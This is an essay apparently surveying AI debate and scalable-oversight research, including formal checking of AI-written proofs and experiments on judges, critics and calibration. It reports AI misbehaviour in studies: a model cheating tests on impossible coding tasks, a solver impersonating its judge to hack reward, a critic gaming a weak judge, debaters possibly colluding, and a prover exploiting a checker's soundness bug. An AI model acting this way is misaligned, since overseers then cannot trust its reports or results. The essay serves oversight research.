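The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people recompiled the code without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's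 *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent offline rebuild exactly reproduced the proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

Alpöge now wants to understand the proof better, simplify it and explain it, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to its methods, as unwire.hk reports. A much shorter version would help enormously for understanding the proof, but would change very little for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true.

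The judge still has to trust the checker. Lean has had a *soundness bug*, an error that can let a kernel accept a proof of something false. Such a bug might almost never matter in ordinary use, but a capable prover could search for it and exploit it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual defence of comparing kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. This defence again relies on the presumption of independence, and it could fail if the programmers had all misread the same rule.

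The checks on the Riemann proof went further. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A judge who relies on these checks still trusts some software and hardware, but people can examine both for years before any particular prover uses them.

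### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Unlike the Riemann proof, OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 did not come entirely in checkable form. It consisted of 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived papers. OpenAI also revised fourteen other papers.

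Xena notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the view that only checked proofs deserve trust, because the three papers shared one error, and a single error in a random paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code. The better reason to trust the checked results is that a kernel would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step.

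A judge who trusted only fully checked arguments would have set aside more than half of the release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, the judge would mostly be rejecting true results to avoid accepting a few false ones. This does little harm in pure mathematics, where someone can add the missing code later, but it does more when the unproved claim is a warning that a drug is dangerous.

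### Whether the statement says what was meant

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. For example, in Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A reader who doesn't know this may misread a correct theorem.

A more basic problem was that some of OpenAI's Lean code did not contain the paper's main theorem. This was true for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, according to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but anyone who heard "this paper comes with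 Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Xena recommends tests for AI-written code and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

The text and the code can also prove a result in different ways. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who checked the code and then relied on an intermediate step in the paper would be relying on a step that Lean's kernel had not checked.

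For Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, the disagreement is about the statement that was proved. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists in a certain mathematical sense. Five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, objects that the official description of the prize problem rules out this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties.

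To settle that objection, which doesn't depend on finding an error in the million lines, experts have to compare a formal statement and its definitions with a few sentences of English. Formal checking has narrowed the dispute to a text short enough for people to examine. Similarly, for OpenAI's set of proofs from August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation had twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

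A dishonest prover would now try to hide the flaw in the statement, so it helps if someone else has already written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. Verifiers used two independent tools to confirm that he had proved exactly this statement. Few practical questions come with a formal statement that specialists wrote and published before anyone had a stake in the answer.

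### Claims with no formal statement

For many questions, nobody knows how to write an argument that can be fully checked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues began with laws and contracts because the correctness of these documents depends on how people interpret them, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A program can check that a contract defines every term it uses, but not that the contract is fair.

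A formal proof about a plan takes its assumptions about the world as premises. Lean could confirm Alice's figure of one in 10,000 for the dam on the assumption that the two gates jam independently, but the proof would still be valid if Bob was right that they don't. Similarly, one can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something users need, or the hardware may behave differently from the model in the proof.

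The physicist Matt Strassler argues in Planet Musings (2026), a collection of blog posts, that even if an AI invented seven new theories of quantum gravity, only experiments could show which of them describes our universe. A judge who trusts only fully checked arguments would have to treat experimental results as premises and decide separately how far to believe them. The policy therefore helps most in mathematics and much less in the cases that led people to propose debate.

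Doubly-efficient debate partly addresses this because its steps can be questions for human judgement. In that case, "fully checked" means only that people would endorse each step if asked. The basic protocol assumes that their answers are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

### Proofs that no person has surveyed

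Philosophers were debating whether to trust proofs that no person could fully check by hand long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could work through by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole of it. He thought that accepting the Appel-Haken proof brought something like experiment into mathematics. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that we need surveyability to check a proof, but it is not part of what makes something a proof. If a program can do the checking, Teller's reply leaves little reason to insist that a person survey the proof.

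Kenny Easwaran proposed a different standard in 2009 in response to Don Fallis, who had asked why mathematicians reject *probabilistic proofs* when they accept long proofs that may well contain errors. One such method tests whether a number is prime using randomly chosen numbers. If the number is composite, each choice has at least a three in four chance of showing that it is, so the chance that fifty choices all fail is below one in 10³⁰.

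Easwaran answered that such evidence is not *transferable*. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps in the text. Someone who reads a record of the fifty tests also has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random, because a dishonest author could have searched for fifty that fail to reveal anything.

The same objection applies to the spot checks and debates in earlier sections. A hundred clean tests should persuade a judge who chose them at random, but a reader of the results must trust the judge's account. A debate transcript persuades only a reader who believes that Bob was trying to win and able to find the flaw. A reader of a Lean file can run the check again without trusting its author. But a reader of 17 million lines considers the program's verdict rather than the steps, so this is not quite transferability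 in Easwaran's sense. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. Anyone can test that authority with a second checker, however.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians in 2026 accept these proofs as correct but consider the work unfinished. According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. With Appel and Haken's proof, people understood the strategy and left only the cases to a computer, whereas they did not yet understand even the strategy of the Riemann proof. On November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem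 as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk.

Reactions to OpenAI's release were harsher. Strassler thought most of the papers might be correct but seemed "pretty useless", because there aren't enough experts to verify them and turn them into something people can learn from. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional group with a reported 752 members, rejected the claim that the release advanced the subject. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science "that centres human understanding", according to The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. Others have adopted the tools for their own work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify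 their own papers.

Concern for understanding has shaped the 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made all submissions public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

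Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should show that the authors understand their work, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video can't replace checking the proof, because an author can clearly explain a wrong argument. A reviewer could also in principle reject a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis under these rules, because Alpöge released his before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

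## The view that trained judgement is enough

An experienced referee often has a good idea of whether a long paper is right before checking much of it, because they have read hundreds of papers and later learned which were wrong. If a model could learn to do the same, a judge might not need a theory of logical uncertainty, a special debate protocol or a complete transcript. Developers would train the model on claims they already know to be true or false, then rely on its credences for claims that nobody has checked.

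Barnes and Christiano allowed for this view in 2020. They hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning about it step by step and generalising from data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. They thought that when no argument for a decision is small or robust enough to check, overseers would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or some reason to trust what the model had learned from its training data.

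Jacob Pfau is more optimistic about that trust. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about their protocol, he wrote that experience with current models already gives strong grounds to expect them to keep generalising "usably" from checkable domains to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. He concluded that the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make this generalisation more reliable. But a model can be usable and still be wrong one time in ten, so whether usable generalisation is enough depends on how reliable the model has to be.

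### Learning the prior

Many rules can fit the same training data but disagree about new cases. Which rule a network learns depends on details of the training method that have little to do with what a sensible person would believe. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes letting people's sense of what is plausible decide how the model extrapolates.

Suppose that D is a large collection of past questions with known answers, and we want answers to some new questions. Nobody has time to read all of D. The method therefore searches for a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions and rules of thumb. People say how plausible Z is on its face, and what answer y they would expect to a question x if they took Z for granted. A model f learns to imitate these expectations, and the search looks for the Z that maximises

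log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers the questions in D. The model also trains on people's answers to a sample of the new questions, so it never has to extrapolate from old questions to new ones. People do that themselves, by reasoning from Z.

Suppose D records 100 long arguments of a similar kind, 80 of which turned out to be sound. A note that puts the chance of soundness at 80% scores 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2, or about −50.0, on the sum. A note that puts it at 50% scores 100 ln 0.5, or about −69.3. The second note wins only if people find the first more than 200 million times less plausible than the second. A third note could list all 100 outcomes and score 0, the maximum possible. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, and if people find them all equally plausible, each has a log prior of about −69.3. The 80% note still wins unless people find it extremely implausible, and it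 gives the judge a credence for the next argument of this kind.

A few pages of notes can't hold everything a large network learns, so Christiano imagined Z growing into something like a library, with debate or amplification working out what it implies for each question. This brings the original problem back, because a debater can give an obfuscated argument about what the library implies. In later replies to readers, Christiano wrote that Z would probably have to look a lot like a network's weights, and that finding it might be the original problem in another form. Barnes's simplified account, *Imitative Generalisation*, calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

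Even a working version of learning the prior would only control average quality. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reader, imagined training a model on N human answers and then using it to answer 10N more questions. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed and said that some kind of adversarial training would have to deal with failures this rare. But adversarial training needs a standard for telling good behaviour from bad, which learning the prior was meant to provide.

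### How well confidence matches results

Credences are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the claims given a credence of 70% are true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a judge, who needs help mainly with hard claims.

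Models also favour their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when they had given it than when a user had, largely regardless of whether it was right. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user but up to 60% when it was their own. Mathematical proofs show a similar pattern. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that models, all now old, admitted they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

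The most relevant recent test is by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or unclearly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

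| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

These credences are about solving a conjecture, not about whether it is true. But one cause of the overconfidence, the model's repeatedly treating a plausible reduction as a full proof, applies directly to unchecked steps. The model put a 90% chance on solving one problem, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't establish.

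The way the model chose the problems probably widened the gap between its estimates and the results. Suppose it had made rough estimates for thousands of open problems, too high about as often as too low, and kept only those above 50%. The list would then be full of problems whose estimates happened to be too high. We can't tell from the study how much of the gap this explains. A judge who sees only arguments that a prover selected for being convincing faces the same bias.

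The model's stated chances were still informative. When a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. Someone with this record could correct the model's figures, because the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The corrected figures would be rough, since they rest on only nine successes, but a referee's judgement also improves through this kind of correction.

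*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) used such records to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This supports the view that trained judgement is enough, because an overseer may be able to get good credences from a separate model without relying on the prover to report its confidence honestly. However, the study used ordinary exam questions with short answers, and nobody had chosen them to fool the predictor.

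### What a critic adds without training

Another way to improve a judge's credences is to add a critic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 over three rounds, citing sources. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, across 448 sessions of each.

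Their credences improved as well. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a credence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges did only slightly better than that. The experiment couldn't have revealed obfuscation, because the claims were short and neither debater had room to build a long argument with a hidden flaw.

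In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used models as judges. A proposer answered a problem in code, logic or mathematics, and a critic, who was free to agree, commented on the answer. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the answer was correct. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

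| Task and models (debater / judge) | Full debate | Answer and first critique | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
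| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as an improvement over consultancy in five of the eight settings. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so debate only undid the harm caused by the proposer's speeches. Where debate clearly helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than the later rebuttals.

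In an example from Elasky and colleagues' earlier version of the post, one message from a critic was enough to change a judge's verdict. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied samples and accepted the program. The critic explained the minimum and suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, which the program should have rejected because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

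In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of checks that relied on a special case the program didn't contain, and confidently rejected the objection. Weaker judges often stopped checking once there was a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Even the stronger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, which suggests that it was often just agreeing with the critic.

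Letting such a judge look up a few facts wouldn't necessarily help. The judge might confirm a dishonest debater's true but irrelevant remark and take it as support for the debater's whole case.

Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, objected that letting the critic choose to agree makes the experiment a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The experiment is also a poor test for obfuscation, because the proposers weren't trying to hide anything and a critic can refute a wrong program with a single counterexample. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument has nothing as definite to offer.

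### Training the debaters

Judges may do worse once debaters have practised on them. But Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, after an earlier attempt had failed to improve accuracy significantly. They used a two-choice version of QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time.

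*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models under the prover-estimator protocol. Guan and Hou also used QuALITY, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, supplied the true answers for subclaims by majority vote. The estimator learned directly from these answers by minimising its Brier score. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning and updated once for every five estimator updates.

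Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without lasting improvement. The prover barely changed during training, and it often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and did no better.

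Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically produce something that training can reach. They say the failure is structural and not due to scale. But their limitations include small models and little computing power, and the incentives go untested when the prover can't write a relevant subclaim. They also acknowledge that their debate trees were shallow, that they had no measure of obfuscation, and that the system failed to learn even when nobody was trying to deceive it. The result is evidence about how hard the protocol is to run with small models, and provides almost none about whether it stops obfuscation.

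Wells and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler game in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. Qwen3-30B proposed and criticised solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Training on this game raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training directly on the correct answers.

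Meanwhile, in the longer version of the game, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer kept improving anyway, perhaps because a good solution was still its best chance of winning.

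Wells and colleagues warn that the plots come from a single random seed and that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also limited each message to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The false alarms resemble a dishonest critic's claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake, but this critic won by sounding certain about short solutions. A better judge could have recognized the false alarms by reading the solutions, which a judge can't do with an obfuscated argument.

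*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used stronger models and harder problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right.

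Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to reflect whether her solutions were correct, and her accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

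The team had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get these results, and set the limit at between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Prompting him to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training. In their summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They accept this because only Alice's first answer matters once the system is in use. But they admit that Bob often relied on bold type and capital letters, and that the word limit may keep him from explaining a subtle flaw.

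This experiment could have missed obfuscation. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and each problem had one short final answer. The researchers did not separate errors that Bob could locate from errors that he could only suspect, so a few obfuscated solutions from Alice would have looked like ordinary mistakes in the results.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests a substitute for training that takes less compute: a model writes several responses and the experimenters keep the one that scores best. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming problems, logic puzzles and formal proofs before weaker judges. Choosing the best of ten responses raised accuracy by 20–40% and, in some cases, was enough to exploit the judge. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. Selecting the critic's responses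 as well as the proposer's made no measurable difference.

This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten can find only tricks that a model already uses fairly often, while long training can find new ones. A fixed critic might then be good enough against best-of-ten selection but useless against long training. Which result holds in real training matters a great deal, because the best defence of trained judgement relies on an opponent that keeps learning.

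### Why the experiments miss obfuscation

Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original debate paper had lacked the power to detect obfuscation. Researchers therefore had little reason to study the problem in detail. He wanted more experiments with people, and datasets built to test for obfuscated arguments.

Barnes replied that experimenters should use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question. She would also ask whether a protocol gets the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a small improvement takes many debates, so each one has to be low-effort and shallow. Irving agreed that her human experiments differed from later ones partly in their high standard.

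The statistics support her. Suppose obfuscation reduces a judge's accuracy from 70% to 69%. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates, which would give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, too large to detect the drop. Detecting it by the usual statistical standards would take about 33,000 debates in each condition. A protocol that was right 99% of the time would make only four or five mistakes in 448 debates, and researchers could read all of those debates to find out what went wrong.

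The 2026 experiments with models don't resolve Irving's complaint. They show that critics can expose findable mistakes, and that both sides learn to exploit a weak judge. None of them included arguments with a planted flaw that neither debater could locate. Guan and Hou propose such a test for later work, with deep trees, hidden flaws and some branches much harder to check than others. They would run it only after the system has learned to handle ordinary debates.

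### When an adversary chooses the steps

The main objection to trained judgement is that good calibration on ordinary questions may not hold when an adversary picks the questions. Suppose a model gives a credence of 99% to each of a million mathematical steps, and 990,000 of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but 10,000 of the steps are false. A prover who can recognise only 1% of the false steps still has 100 to choose from, and the model will give each of them a credence of 99%. Christiano accepted that learning the prior has this weakness, and agreed that an image classifier trained in this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it.

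The prover of an obfuscated argument doesn't need to know which steps are false, because a judge can assign the right credence to every step and still not know whether the conclusion is true. A trained judge would have to learn how often whole arguments of this kind have true conclusions.

The best reply is to train against that adversary. Whenever the prover finds an argument that fools the judge, the trainers tell the judge the right answer, the judge adjusts, and the prover has to look for a new weakness. The prover-estimator theorem gives this reply some support by showing that a reasonably small Bob can produce estimates that a given Alice can't exploit.

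Even successful training might only teach the judge to be appropriately uncertain. If nothing the judge can observe distinguishes honest arguments from obfuscated ones, it has to give them all the same credence, so it can't reject the obfuscated ones without rejecting the honest ones too. To do better, it would have to detect a difference that nobody has managed to describe, much as an expert can sense which approaches to a problem tend to get messy. Whether such differences exist is an empirical question, and training is a reasonable way to look for them.

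A small result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that a model may be better at telling whether a solution is right than at explaining why to a judge. When they trained Bob on the true answers, he learned to classify a fixed set of Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. The result favours using Bob's trained judgement directly, but Alice wasn't learning to fool him during the experiment.

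Among these experiments, only Guan and Hou trained a prover and a probability estimator against each other, and their prover hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against a learning critic but kept the judge fixed. So the best reply to the objection is still mostly untested, even on problems with known answers.

Training a judge to resist deception would also have to work on problems without known answers. Trainers can correct a fooled judge only if they know the truth, so they have to use problems from mathematics, programming and similar fields. Pfau expects models to generalise from such problems to looser questions, but resistance to deception would have to generalise along with ordinary accuracy. A prover might find tricks for arguing about experimental design that have no counterpart in mathematics, and the judge would never have practised against them.

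The opponent also has to stay strong and hostile. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in training prevents it. A judge trained against one prover may therefore not withstand a stronger one later. They add that debate gives accurate rewards only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. They plan to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, because a Bob who wanted to help Alice could leave her best tricks out of the judge's training.

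## Whether true claims usually have arguments that tolerate errors

Under both prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice can count on winning only if she has a stable argument for her claim. Good debate rules are enough if most of the true claims that matter have stable arguments, and the judge then never needs a credence for an unchecked step. But if many of these claims depend on long arguments in which every step must be correct, judges following these rules will reject much of what a stronger reasoner knows, and people will need some other way to decide which of those arguments to trust.

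In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described two kinds of hope about obfuscated arguments. One is that they rarely come up in practice. The other is that some protocol can show whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one.

### How obfuscation could be rare

Obfuscated arguments would be rare if liars found them hard to build. The method Barnes published with Christiano requires, at every step, a subclaim that both debaters consider about 50% likely. She now finds it plausible that the method fails under fairly weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge. Suppose Alice splits a false claim in two, twenty times in a row, and Bob always disputes the half he trusts less. If he picks the false half 50% of the time, he reaches the final false subclaim about once in a million debates. At 60% he reaches it about once in 27,000, and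 at 90% about once in eight. Bob therefore needs solid knowledge at every level, because a vague feel for the subject hardly helps him.

Obfuscation would also matter little if honest debaters usually had a compact, stable argument for whatever they knew. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, though they may be uncommon. The honest debaters' argument trees about physics that needed every step to hold don't settle the question, because the debaters may have overlooked independent lines of evidence.

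### Whether the debaters would have found a flaw

A protocol of the kind Barnes hopes for could accept some arguments that are both long and fragile. It would have to distinguish between arguments like those in the dispute over whether RSA-2048 is prime, where Bob's proof that the number is composite and Alice's search through a million intervals both fail if one step fails.

If someone secretly altered Bob's proof to rely on the false lemma that N is prime whenever dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1, a debater who knows number theory would suspect the lemma at once, because it reverses Fermat's little theorem. The lemma fails for N = 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2³⁴⁰ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1. Alice's search, by contrast, already contains a false step that neither debater can find without factoring the number. The debaters' concepts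 match the structure of the proof, but the debaters can't use them to tell which interval holds a factor.

A judge could try to measure this difference by planting errors in copies of an argument and counting how many the opponent finds. The more planted errors the opponent finds, the stronger the evidence for the argument if it finds none in the original. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the ones a dishonest prover would make, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what those look like.

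The judge can't simply ask the debaters, because a dishonest Alice would also say that Bob would have noticed any mistake. Barnes adds that even a successful protocol wouldn't elicit all of a model's knowledge, since there may be no argument for some of it that people can understand.

### Where evidence accumulates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable wherever people settle questions by combining many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as in empirical science and legal argument. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies favour, but they don't count how many real arguments are stable.

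Researchers who pool medical trials do a similar check called a leave-one-out analysis, in which they recalculate the average result with each trial removed in turn. Suppose nine equally large trials of a drug find a benefit of 2 points and a tenth finds 20. The average is 3.8 points, but it drops to 2 without the tenth trial, so the estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on one trial, although the finding that there is a benefit doesn't. If all ten trials find 2 points, removing any one of them doesn't change the average. But the drug may still be useless if every trial used the same questionnaire and that questionnaire overstates the benefit by 2 points.

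Software tests are another source of repeated evidence. In prover-estimator debate, a programmer, Alice, would have to supply enough reliable tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts each test individually. This approach works well for the claim that a program handles ordinary requests correctly, but much less well for the claim that no input lets an attacker in, because a single such input makes that claim false.

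Tests are also weaker evidence when the code's author is trying to pass them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. If the same trick passed a hundred tests, those passes are little evidence that the code is correct.

I think these examples make it likely that stable arguments are common in subjects built on repeated observation. They are weaker evidence about claims in general, because scientists tend to choose questions they can study that way.

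### Three sources with one error

Machine translation provides a real case of sources that look independent but share an error. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes producing reference translations for a competition in which ten language pairs had no human ones. Seven AI models translated 3,277 documents, and three programs that estimate quality without a reference scored every candidate. The programs ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. After the team added a penalty from a language identifier, the method selected no text in the wrong language.

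Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose that each of three programs gets about 10% of translations wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If half of each program's errors instead come from a weakness that all three share, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and all three are wrong together about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. Adding more programs with the same weakness cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

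The judge can't discover the shared weakness by studying how often the programs agree. Suppose that three sources answer yes-or-no questions, that half of the true answers are yes, and that each source is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They would agree just as often if a random fifth of the questions misled all of them, so that each gave the opposite of the answer it would otherwise have given.

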